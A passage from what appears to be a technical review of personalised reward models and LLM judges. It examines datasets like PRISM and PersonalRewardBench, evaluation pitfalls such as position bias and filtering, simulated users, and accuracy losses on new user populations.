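| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% |

The largest judge scored 3.9 points higher with interaction history than with demographics. The smallest judge did better with demographics, perhaps because it couldn't draw conclusions from long examples. Zhang and colleagues put past choices directly into the prompt, and both an 8B and a 70B Llama scored about 3 points higher than with demographics. History therefore seems to be the better data to collect if the judge is capable enough to use it.

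A user can also write down what they want. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 different kinds of user context on a sample of PRISM. Accuracy was 62.4% with no context, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a persona that o3 inferred, and 64.2% with the user's own statement of how an AI should respond. Combining the persona, the statement and the user's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality matter raised accuracy to 66.2%. These differences are small and reported without margins of error, but they suggest that a few sentences from the user can improve accuracy about as much as an inferred persona, and that the two partly complement each other.

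Users' written statements of their preferences seem to stay accurate over time. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Participants also found personalisation more acceptable when it used their own judgments and stated wishes, rating it 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits. People who return to a study about AI preferences may be unusually willing to state theirs.

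### Missing records of returning users

A company that personalises an assistant could learn from hundreds of conversations with each user. Ryan and colleagues typically had fewer than 25 comparisons per user, and wrote in 2025 that academia had no large, real dataset with longer histories for each user. Dong and colleagues name cost and privacy as obstacles to collecting one.

The closest public substitute is probably the data from Kirk and colleagues, who linked the 530 returning participants' new judgments to their old ones. But this gives two sets of judgments made two years apart, not a continuous record. Covering a variety of topics also takes a lot of participants' time, since the follow-up averaged 52 minutes per person and covered four conversation topics.

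*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analyses chat logs from about 2,000 long-term users who were active over at least 15 days, with a median of 14 sessions each. But ordinary chat logs contain only one response to each request, so they don't record which of two responses the user would have picked. Benchmarks for long-term personalisation often use invented users instead. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), for example, builds its conversations around 100 synthetic profiles with 13 preferences each.

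A useful long record would also include what users thought of responses later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their first ratings after acting on a response, especially for accuracy and relevance. Someone may prefer the short laptop answer at first, then change their mind when the fix fails. Nearly all of these predictors learn from comparisons made on the spot, which don't include that later judgment.

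## How predictions are tested, and the results on shared platforms

Pairwise accuracy is measured differently for scalar reward models and LLM judges, and details of the procedure can change a score by as much as the difference between methods.

### One response at a time or both at once

A scalar reward model's prediction is the response it scores higher, but a judge that reads both responses at once can change its verdict with their order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Choosing at random would reverse it on half. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the older Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs, so position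 must have decided many of its verdicts.

Testers can shuffle the order at random, so that a bias towards the first response helps as often as it hurts, or they can run every pair in both orders. With both orders, they also need a rule for contradictory verdicts. Suppose a judge's verdict depends on the order for a share f of the pairs, and the judge is right on a share a of the rest. If each verdict counts separately, every contradictory pair yields one right answer and one wrong one, so

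$$\text{accuracy} = (1-f)\,a + \tfrac{1}{2} f$$

If a judge contradicts itself on 40% of pairs and is right on 70% of the rest, its accuracy is 62% when contradictory pairs get half credit. It is 42% when those pairs count as errors and 70% when the tester drops them. Counting them as errors is therefore unfair to judges when they are compared with scalar models, which always give one answer and get credit for lucky guesses.

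*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested small GPT, Ministral and Gemma models on texts that people had already ranked, and found position bias mostly on pairs that were close in the human ranking. Judges will therefore look less consistent on a benchmark of hard pairs than they would be on ordinary requests.

### Splits, averages and margins of error

To test prediction for unseen users, researchers must split the data by user, not by comparison. The test requests should also be new, because a model can memorise its training pairs. When Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama reward model with past comparisons in its prompt, it was right on 99.8% of training pairs from one dataset but only 51.9% of test pairs with new requests.

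Researchers can average accuracy over comparisons or over users. If one user supplies 90 comparisons and nine others supply 10 each, a predictor that is right 70% of the time for the first user and 50% for the others scores 60% averaged over comparisons but 52% averaged over users. The average over users fits the aim of personalisation better, though it is noisy when most people supply only a few comparisons.

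For n independent comparisons and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 284 comparisons and an accuracy of 68%, that is 5.4 points in each direction. But comparisons from the same person are not independent. If each user supplies m comparisons and the predictor's successes on them have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m−1)ρ. With eight comparisons per user and a correlation of 0.1, the true interval is about 1.3 times as wide as the formula suggests. Resampling whole users instead of single comparisons takes this into account.

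### Three ways to simulate a user

Researchers often test on simulated users, whose true preferences are known. The results depend heavily on how the researchers make these users.

**Users who follow one rating.** UF-P-2 is the helpfulness-or-honesty data used to test VPL. It is built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which every response has separate ratings for several qualities. Each simulated user follows one of these ratings. UF-P-4 adds a user who follows the instruction-following rating and one who follows the truthfulness rating. Neither benchmark tests prediction for unseen users, because each uses the same users for training and testing.

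Because UF-P-2 leaves out the pairs on which its two users agree, a model without user information must score about 50%. A single past choice is in principle enough to tell the users apart, provided the model can recognise which response is more helpful and which more honest. In UF-P-4, some of the users can still agree on a pair, which gives a pooled model something to learn. Wang and colleagues report the following accuracies for two small base models:

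| Benchmark | Users in the test | Pooled model | Best personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 2, both also in training | 50% | 74% to 75% |
| UF-P-4 | 4, all also in training | 58% | 64% to 65% |
| PersonalLLM | 120, of whom 100 also in training | 49% to 50% | 61% to 63% |

The benefit of personalisation falls from about 25 points on UF-P-2 to about 6 on UF-P-4, with the same method and source of ratings. Much of the gain on UF-P-2 therefore comes from the choice of pairs.

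**Users who combine reward models.** For PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues took ten existing reward models and gave each simulated user i a random set of weights:

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{i,b}\, \text{RM}_b(x,y), \qquad w_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$$

The Dirichlet distribution produces positive weights that sum to 1. If α is very small, each user's preferences mostly follow one of the ten models, while a large α gives everyone nearly equal weights and similar tastes. For each of 10,402 requests, the simulated users choose among eight responses from LLMs that were strong at the time, so that no response is obviously bad. In a population of 1,000 such users, the most popular response won a majority for only about half of the requests. When a reward model instead received 1,000 written personas in its prompt, one response won a majority for close to 90% of requests.

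Zollo and colleagues don't claim that these users closely resemble people, and they present the benchmark as a place to develop methods. It favours methods that use reward factorization, because the formula above has exactly the form they assume, a weighted sum of shared reward functions. A factorized model could therefore in principle represent every one of these users perfectly, but nobody knows whether it could do the same for real people.

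Results under the name PersonalLLM aren't always comparable either. Dong, Hu and colleagues used eight reward models directly as users, and their pooled model reached 74%, compared with about 50% in the table. Wang and colleagues report only a combined accuracy for 100 known users and 20 new ones, which could hide poor results for the new ones.

**Users played by an LLM.** An LLM can also be given a description of a person and asked to choose as that person would. Kirk and colleagues tested this against real people's choices by having GPT-4o play the PRISM participants who returned for their second study. The prompt contained each participant's demographics, values and wishes for how an AI should behave. In one version of the test, GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations, each with a different model, and then ranked the models.

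Across all participants, the simulated rankings were almost perfectly correlated with the real ones (r = 0.99), although the top two models swapped places. For individuals, GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings, collected in the same session, agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

The study also reports Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, GPT-4o's τ of 0.22 means that it ordered 61% of pairs as the participant did. The participants' own τ of 0.57 corresponds to about 79%. When GPT-4o also held the conversations in the participant's place, its share fell to about 56%. Simulated users can therefore be accurate enough for choosing between two models for a whole population even when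 they predict each person's preferences poorly.

Simulated conversations are also easier to interpret than real ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used Llama 3.3 70B to extract facts and preferences from both kinds, and paid annotators to check 1,983 of them. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of those from real conversations. The most common problem was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". The annotators agreed only modestly with each other, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a judge that does well with invented users may do worse when real people reveal less about themselves.

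### How PersonalRewardBench selects its comparisons

For these reasons, results based on real users' choices are the most informative. Their main source is PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built by applying three filters to data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It is separate from *Personalized RewardBench*, which uses written rubrics to determine the right answer.

1. **Enough data.** They kept only users with at least five comparisons, since anyone with fewer could not supply both context and test data.
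2. **Room for disagreement.** GPT-4o-mini removed requests and responses about which reasonable people would not disagree. "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" passes, while a request to sort seven numbers does not. On hand-labelled examples, this filter was right 83% of the time.
3. **No consensus among judges.** Five LLMs judged every remaining pair in both orders, without information about the user. The team removed pairs on which all five agreed. The aim was to discard pairs with one obviously bad response and pairs where the user had probably clicked the wrong button.

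On PRISM, where users rate each response from 1 to 100, the team also dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. The filters removed most of the data:

| After this step | Chatbot Arena comparisons (users) | PRISM comparisons (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 ratings (1,396) |
| At least five comparisons | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Room for disagreement | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
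| No consensus among judges | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The paper gives the final number of PRISM users as 720 in some places and 723 in others, and its split adds up to 723. About 1% of the original Arena users remain. They are unusually active, and the best answers to their remaining requests depend more on taste than usual, so the results may not hold for a typical Arena visitor.

The planned split was 40% of users for training, 10% for tuning and 50% for testing, with active and less active users spread evenly across the three groups. The PRISM split was close to this, with 280, 65 and 378 users. The Arena split was made before the last two filters, which removed different numbers of users from each group and left 23, 19 and 89. Only the last 30% of each test user's comparisons count toward the test results.

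### The results

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Predictor | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without user context | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 52.8% ± 1.2 |
| Judge with demographics | no data | 54.1% ± 1.2 |
| Judge with stored memories | 58.1% ± 4.1 | 54.2% ± 1.2 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe prompts, best version | 61.6% ± 4.0 | 55.2% ± 1.3 |
| GPO | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 56.5% ± 1.2 |
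| VPL | 54.9% ± 5.7 | 58.2% ± 1.8 |
| PAL | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |
| Scalar reward model with SynthesizeMe personas and examples | 69.7% ± 5.3 | 62.7% ± 1.7 |

The pooled model beat the best personalised judge by almost 7 points on Arena and 9 on PRISM, and it beat the earlier personalised models by 6 to 13. Its lead over the judge is clear on PRISM, but on Arena the intervals overlap and the test set is small. The published Arena percentages fit a total of 284 comparisons, about three per user, of which the pooled model got 194 right, about 19 more than the judge. The judge's score may also be slightly inflated, because it is the highest of five versions' scores.

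The judges' intervals on Arena are narrower than the pooled model's, and probably narrower than they should be. The judges' percentages fit 568 verdicts, twice the 284 comparisons, which suggests that each judge answered every comparison with the responses in both orders and that the calculation treated the two answers as independent. GPO's percentages fit the same pattern. Ryan and colleagues had adapted it to read both responses in one prompt, so here it isn't strictly a scalar reward model. On PRISM, a turn with four responses yields six overlapping comparisons. If Ana rates one response far above the other three, three of the six comparisons record the same fact. The PRISM intervals are therefore probably too narrow for every method.

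The ranking seems reliable. When Zhang and colleagues reran the 8B baselines for their work on P-GenRM, the pooled model was again well ahead of the judge with SynthesizeMe prompts and of GPO, VPL and PAL. The judge scored 61.1% on Arena and 54.7% on PRISM, and the other three scored between 56.7% and 58.3%. But the rerun used the same benchmark, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold for other users.

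### Why the pooled model was ahead

The scalar reward model that outscored the judges has no information about individual users, so it gives Ana and Ben the same prediction. It still beat every earlier method that tried to distinguish between users. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas and examples to the scalar model gained four more correct answers out of 284 on Arena and lowered accuracy on PRISM. The pooled model succeeds by predicting what these users have in common, even though the benchmark's makers chose the pairs for being matters of taste.

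The pooled model also had far more data because it trained on the unfiltered collections. The earlier personalised models need several comparisons from each user, so they trained on filtered data. The filtered Arena data contain only 23 training users, which is very few for methods that have to learn how people differ. PAL also ran with just two prototypes and an LLM with fixed weights. The scores of 55% to 57% on Arena therefore reflect how these methods perform when data are scarce more than how personalised scalar models perform in general.

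The judges were not trained on data from these platforms, except possibly by their makers. The pooled model could learn what Arena voters reward, such as a certain length or format. It could also learn to recognise the style of the stronger LLMs, since many of the same LLMs probably wrote responses in both the training and test data. A fairer test of the two families would include a judge fine-tuned on the same comparisons, or a scalar model trained elsewhere.

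### Whether the pooled model had seen the test users

Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled model on all the data except the test users' target comparisons. The training data could therefore include those users' earlier choices, in which case the model had already seen data from them. Any advantage from this was probably small on Arena, where by a rough estimate these choices made up 3% of the training data and the model had no information about who made them. The personalised judges also received some of these choices in their prompts.

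On PRISM, the share was perhaps 15%. A more serious problem is that the training data may have implied some of the test answers. Suppose a user ranked three responses to one request in the order A, B, C, and the filters kept only the comparison of A with C. If the other two comparisons stayed in the unfiltered training data, the model could learn that A beats B and B beats C, which implies that A beats C. How often this happened is unclear, but it could have raised the pooled model's score on PRISM. Removing every comparison by a test user from the training data would show whether it did.

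### How the third filter lowers judges' scores

Removing the pairs on which five LLM judges agree also removes many pairs that judges get right. Suppose five judges agree on 50 of 100 pairs, and their choice matches the user's in 40 of those. On the other 50, a typical judge is right 55% of the time. Its accuracy over all 100 pairs is (40 + 27.5)/100, or 67.5%. After the filter, the same judge's accuracy is 55%.

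The filter probably makes the test harder for a scalar model too, since pairs that are easy for judges tend to be easy for other models. But it selects directly for the judges' mistakes and disagreements, not for the scalar model's. Two of the five filtering models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, were later tested as judges in the benchmark. The filter also keeps every pair on which any of the five changed its verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. A judge that does this scores 50% on the pair when both orders count.

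It is hard to tell how much this filter affects accuracy without scores on the unfiltered data. In an earlier study by Dong, Hu and Collier, GPT-4 predicted 73% of choices on PRISM pairs that had not been filtered this way, even with almost no information about the user. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI's more capable o3 model reached only 56.3% on the PRISM portion of PersonalRewardBench without user context. The pairs in the earlier study may have been easier for other reasons, but the size of the gap suggests that the selection of pairs affects accuracy more than most of the methods in the table do.

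### Stronger judges and familiar data

Results from an 8-billion-parameter judge also understate how well LLM judges can do. Ryan and colleagues tested larger models without user context. On Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1%, about the same as the 8B pooled model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues measured 64.5% for o3. These models all date from 2025, so current ones might do better.

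On PRISM, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.5%, about the same as GPT-4o-mini and a much smaller Qwen model. If Gemini were simply better at judging responses, it should have outscored them there too. The pattern fits Ryan and colleagues' suspicion that Google had trained its models on the public Arena data. Alternatively, Google might have tuned Gemini to do well with Arena voters in general, without using these particular comparisons. In either case, Gemini's Arena score would partly reflect training on Arena voters' tastes, as the pooled model's does.

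The benchmark therefore mainly measures how much a predictor gains from thousands of earlier choices on the same platform when tested on pairs that LLM judges disagree about. It can't show whether a scalar score or a judge's verdict better predicts one person's preference, because the two kinds of predictor were trained so differently. P-GenRM comes closest to a fair comparison because it was trained on the platforms' data and is also given user context. It beat the pooled model by 5 points on Arena and 2 on PRISM.

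## Why scalar reward models fail on new user populations, and when they do not

Suppose a developer trains a pooled reward model on a platform where 70% of users favour detailed answers and 30% favour short ones. Every user follows this taste in 80% of choices and goes against it in the rest. With no information about who is asking, the model does best by always picking the detailed answer. Its accuracy is

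$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

On another platform, only 30% of users favour detail. The model still picks the detailed answer every time, and its accuracy is now

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

This is worse than guessing. If p is the share of users who favour detail, the model's accuracy is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is below 50% when those users are a minority. A change of population can also raise accuracy. On a platform where 90% of users favour detail, the same model would reach 74%.

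Now suppose a predictor sees five past choices from each user and assumes that the majority of them reflect the user's taste. The chance that at least three of the five do is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.942$$

The predictor is right on 80% of new choices when it has identified the user's taste correctly and on 20% when it hasn't, so its overall accuracy is 0.942 × 0.8 + 0.058 × 0.2, or about 77%. This calculation doesn't depend on the share p, so accuracy is the same on both platforms. Knowing every user's taste would raise it only to 80%.

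Personalised models can still lose accuracy on a new population if they rely on what they learned about the old one. Suppose 90% of training users favour detail, and the predictor combines this with the user's five choices using Bayes' rule. It starts with odds of 9 to 1 for detail, and each choice changes the odds by a factor of 4. If a user picks the short answer three times out of five, the odds are still 9 to 4 for detail, so the predictor favours detail even though the user mostly chose short answers. Compared with simply counting the choices, this method raises accuracy slightly on the training platform, to 78%, but lowers it to 66% on a platform where only 10% of users favour detail.

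An LLM judge with a fixed idea of what people like would lose just as much accuracy as the scalar reward model in this example, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the predictor outputs a number or a written verdict. Real scalar reward models can also fail for reasons the example leaves out. The evidence differs between the three meanings of "new users". Pooled models do about as well for new people on a familiar platform as for people in the training data, but they usually lose accuracy on a new platform. For tastes that were absent from training, theory gives good reasons to expect failure, but the experiments are mostly simulations.

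### New people on a familiar platform

A model that looks up each user's vector by an identifier has no entry for a new person, so it can only treat that person as a generic user.

Models that can accept new users seem to serve them about as well as existing ones. *One Adapts to Any* repeated its split into seen and unseen users 20 times and averaged accuracy over users. Unseen users supplied some comparisons at test time, up to 50 each on Reddit, for the methods that could use them:

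| Predictor | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model (Skywork V2) | 60.5% | 60.1% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Pooled model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| LoRe, a form of reward factorization | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
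| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe prompts | 63.9% | 63.4% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| Meta-learned reward model | 65.3% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.6% |

No method lost more than 0.6 points on unseen users. PAL and LoRe did worse than the pooled model on PRISM for both seen and unseen users, probably because each person supplied too few comparisons to fit personal weights well.

The pooled model's result fits the worked example. The seen and unseen users are random halves of one group, so roughly the same share of each half favours detail. The test therefore supports using a pooled model for the next thousand people who join the same platform, but it provides little evidence about how well the model would work for a launch in another country.

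The LLM judge also came within a point of the pooled model on unseen PRISM users. Ryan and colleagues had found a 9-point gap between the same two kinds of predictor on PersonalRewardBench. The gap on PRISM was probably smaller partly because *One Adapts to Any* did not remove the pairs on which LLM judges agree, although it also tested the judge on only a quarter of each user's comparisons to save time.

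### Learning a good starting point

The meta-learned model in the last row is a scalar model designed to adapt to new users. It learns starting weights for two shared reward functions, chosen so that a few comparisons can adjust the weights to a new user.

The method also tries to protect users whose preferences are hard to predict. It measures each user's loss L_i after the adjustment and multiplies it by a weight:

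$$\tilde{L}_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right) L_i$$

The threshold τ separates the harder half of the users from the easier half, and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weight changes with loss. A user whose loss equals τ gets a weight of 0.5, while a loss 0.5 higher gets 0.73 and one 0.5 lower gets 0.27. Training therefore gives more weight to users the model predicts badly without ignoring the others. Concentrating on only the hardest 10% of users lowered overall accuracy and did not help even those users.

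The meta-learned model's gains are small. The table shows the version built on Skywork V2, while most of the rival methods used representations from the older V1. With V1, the meta-learned model reached 64.9% accuracy on unseen PRISM users and 69.0% on Reddit, 0.7 and 1.2 points above the pooled model. Removing the extra weight on difficult users lowered accuracy on PRISM to 64.5%, and replacing the two shared functions with a single network lowered it to 63.8%.

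For the worst-predicted tenth of unseen PRISM users, accuracy averaged 37.9%, or 37.2% without the extra weight. These figures are low partly because this group was selected by its test results. If true accuracy were 65% for every user, with 20 independent test comparisons each, the lowest tenth would still average about 46%. The measured accuracy is lower than that, which suggests that the model does get some of these users' tastes wrong, though related comparisons from the same conversation would also widen the spread of accuracy across users.

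The method has not been tested on another platform. Its starting weights come from the training population, so they could cause the same problem as the 90% assumption in the example. If a user has the opposite taste and provides only a few comparisons, the weights may not move far enough from their starting values.

### Models that ignore or memorise a user's choices

A model can be given a new user's comparisons and learn nothing from them. Kim and Kim showed this in VPL by plotting the users' vectors z. In UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the vectors for different kinds of user formed one indistinct cluster, but in an easier dataset about pets, where every request was the same, the vectors for the two kinds of user separated clearly.

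VPL's training objective helps explain why a model may learn to ignore z. On the platform where 70% of users favour detail, the lowest possible loss per choice is 0.66 without z and 0.50 when each user's taste is known, a gain of 0.16. But the objective also adds a penalty when z carries information about the user, and this penalty is at least 0.61 for a vector that separates the two tastes perfectly. If the gain on one choice and the penalty had equal weight, ignoring z would give a lower total loss. A developer can lower the weight of the penalty, but real choices depend on many qualities at once, so the gain from knowing any one taste may be smaller than in this example.

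In the models that did use z, Kim and Kim noticed a regular pattern. Swapping all of a user's chosen and rejected responses reversed the sign of the average z and left its spread unchanged. The training term in their remedy enforces this pattern:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here μ is the average of z, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, η balances the two terms, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The loss is zero when the swap reverses μ exactly and leaves the direction of ℓ unchanged. The remedy also lets z follow a more complicated distribution than a bell curve, and makes the reward depend more on z when the signal about the user is strong. In the retest by Wang and colleagues, the remedy did not reliably fix the method.

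The opposite failure is to overfit to the training users. The small Llama reward model that Wang and colleagues trained with past comparisons in its prompt was almost perfect on its training pairs from UF-P-2 but close to chance on new pairs. Without those comparisons, it got only 49.6% of the training pairs right. It therefore used something in the histories to reproduce the training choices without learning what the users liked.

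Wang and colleagues suspect that such models use shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user asked before. If one training user's history always includes a question about sourdough, the model can use that question as a label for the user and memorise the choices that go with it. This shortcut doesn't work for new users, whose histories contain no such label. With few training users, as in PersonalRewardBench's filtered Chatbot Arena data, little prevents a model from learning this way.

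Wang and colleagues propose storing a user's past choices in the reward model's own weights, which makes it harder for the model to ignore which response the user chose. They prove that, in a network with one block that stores choices this way, swapping all the chosen and rejected responses in the user's history exactly reverses the history's effect on the reward gap between two new responses. In their full models, the swap changed 78% of initially correct predictions, while models that read the comparisons in the prompt mostly kept theirs. This is good evidence that the method uses the choices, although the published accuracies do not separate new users from known ones.

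Training a separate reward model for each user removes the need for an encoder but worsens the shortage of data. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), reward models selected the best of several candidate texts for a user. On product reviews, models trained for individual users did worse than a pooled model. On LaMP-5, where the task is to write paper titles, the pooled model did no better than random selection. Both results occurred without a new user population, so some failures seen after a move to a new platform may have existed before the move.

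### What a reward model loses on another dataset

A new platform usually brings different requests and responses from different LLMs, as well as a different mix of tastes, and its labelers may follow different instructions. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured the combined effect on pooled scalar models by training them on one public preference dataset and testing them on others meant to capture the same broad quality, with no data from the test dataset used in training.

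Their main interest is in strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but they also trained models on the datasets' original labels, which is the usual practice. For Llama 3.1 8B and three datasets about helpfulness, the results were as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
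| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Each column's highest score is where the training and test data match. A model trained on another dataset scores 4 to 12 points lower. Across all the tests, which also covered harmlessness and a Qwen model, the average loss was 5.2 points. This is substantial compared with the 1 or 2 points that personalisation often adds, but every score in the table is still above 60%. The datasets agree on much of what makes an answer good and, unlike in the worked example, no change of dataset turned a majority taste into a minority one.

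The datasets differ in several ways that could explain the losses. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's labels record which of two responses a person chose, HelpSteer3 combines graded judgments from several people, and UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4. Le and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences. They also do not follow individual users, so the study can't show how much of the loss comes from people wanting different things.

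One possible reason reward models fail on new user populations is that fine-tuning distorts the LLM's original representations. Fine-tuning usually changes how the model represents the request and response, as well as the last layer, which scores that representation. Suppose the original representation distinguishes between long answers and accurate ones, but the longer answer in the training data is nearly always the more accurate one. Blurring that distinction would do no harm on the training data. On a platform full of long, padded answers, it would cause mistakes, because the last layer could not recover information that the representation no longer contained.

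Le and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps the representation close to its original state. They keep a frozen copy of the LLM during training and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\, D$$

where D is the average squared distance between the two models' internal representations of the response, and λ sets how strongly training discourages change. In the version they recommend, D covers only the last layer before the score.

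For a Llama model trained on weak labels from HelpSteer3, this raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.4% to 61.2%, on UltraFeedback from 68.7% to 71.8%, and on HelpSteer3 itself from 75.7% to 77.6%. The team also trained a simple linear classifier on each model's frozen representations. It predicted choices in Anthropic's data 4.9 points more accurately with the new method's representations, so they seem to keep more useful information.

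These results make distortion a plausible cause, but probably not the main one. The best setting allowed a moderate change in the representation, and stronger penalties did worse. The remedy did not improve the accuracy of a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's data. Across all the moves between datasets, it reduced the average shortfall only from 6.4 to 5.5 points. It was applied only to models trained on weak labels, so it is unknown whether it would reduce the 5.2-point loss of models trained on original labels.

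### How Ma and colleagues built their benchmark

*Personalized RewardBench* by Ma and colleagues comes closer to the problem of new individuals on a new platform. It contains 2,830 Stack Exchange questions, each from a different user, with about five points that the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the team produced a pair of responses in four steps:

1. A search model collects the user's ten most relevant earlier posts as a profile.
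2. Gemini 3 Flash receives the question, the profile and the asker's points, and writes a response of up to 100 words that covers them. This becomes the chosen response.
3. Gemini writes another response to the same question with the same profile, but the prompt now presents the points as things to avoid. This becomes the rejected response.
4. Human annotators rate both responses. If they find a problem, Gemini rewrites the response using their criticism, and a final reviewer checks the result.

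The annotators sent 156 pairs back for changes in the first round and 26 in the second. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the user's points, and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The two responses were meant to be equally good in every other way, but the chosen ones were also somewhat more helpful, averaging 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones.

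For example, a student in the benchmark asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The chosen response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and suggests what to propose. The rejected response advises changing the focus of the research and never mentions the supervisor. Both the student's history and the question itself support the chosen response, so most people would probably pick it without knowing anything about the student.

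A model can therefore score well above 50% without personalising. A simple classifier given only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of" in each response reached 61% to 65% after training on part of the benchmark. The users never chose between the responses, so the benchmark measures whether a model favours answers that cover the asker's stated points.

### How models trained on Chatbot Arena fared

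Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model on Arena comparisons, using Llama models of two sizes, and tested them on these questions. The table gives accuracy without the added user profile. For comparison, it includes Skywork V2, an off-the-shelf scalar model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama but trained on general preference data:

| Model | Size | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
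|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, off the shelf | 8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Pooled model | 8B | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| Pooled model | 3B | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| "SynthesizeMe" | 8B | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| "SynthesizeMe" | 3B | 67.8% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| GPO | 8B | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| GPO | 3B | 63.9% | 65.1% | 63.0% |
| VPL | 8B | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| VPL | 3B | 54.1% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
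| PAL | 8B | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| PAL | 3B | 57.2% | 56.9% | 61.6% |

The 8B pooled model is the clearest case of failure. It trailed Skywork by 7 to 11 points even though both started from the same Llama model, so something in its Arena training hurt it here. On Arena itself, Zhang and colleagues had measured 67% accuracy for a pooled model of this size. PAL did even worse, no better than guessing.

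But the 3B pooled model reached 69% to 71%, about the same as Skywork, after training on the same Arena data. With roughly 770 to 1,070 questions per subject, the margins of error are about 3 points, so chance in the choice of questions doesn't explain the 10- to 14-point gap between the two sizes. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal judgment depends more on efficient use of data than on size, but that doesn't explain why VPL improved with size while PAL got worse. Differences in training settings or an unlucky training run could also explain the gap, and the published results don't include the repeated runs needed to tell.

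The amount of training data may also matter. Ma and colleagues name the personalised Arena set from PersonalRewardBench as their source, and that set has only 1,338 comparisons after filtering. If they used the filtered version, the poor results reflect the small training set more than the move from Arena to Stack Exchange.

The personalised methods were also tested without the information they were designed to use. The benchmark has one question per user and no past comparisons, so VPL and GPO had no choices to infer preferences from. PAL normally stores mixture weights for each known user, but Ma and colleagues replaced these with a small network that predicts the weights from the user's five latest posts. Their "SynthesizeMe" is a trained scalar model that can take a numerical representation of a persona as input. It does not use the reasoning and selected examples of Ryan and colleagues'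 method, and it is not a prompted LLM judge, so its scores do not show how well such a judge transfers.

User text can itself cause errors. The personas written for Arena users are short summaries of their past questions, while the benchmark's user information comes from past forum posts. A network that has learned how such summaries relate to preferences may change its reward arbitrarily when given text written differently, even if that text describes the user accurately. Adding user text raised 12 of the 15 scores at 8B but lowered 10 of the 15 at 3B, so this mismatch may contribute but isn't the whole explanation.

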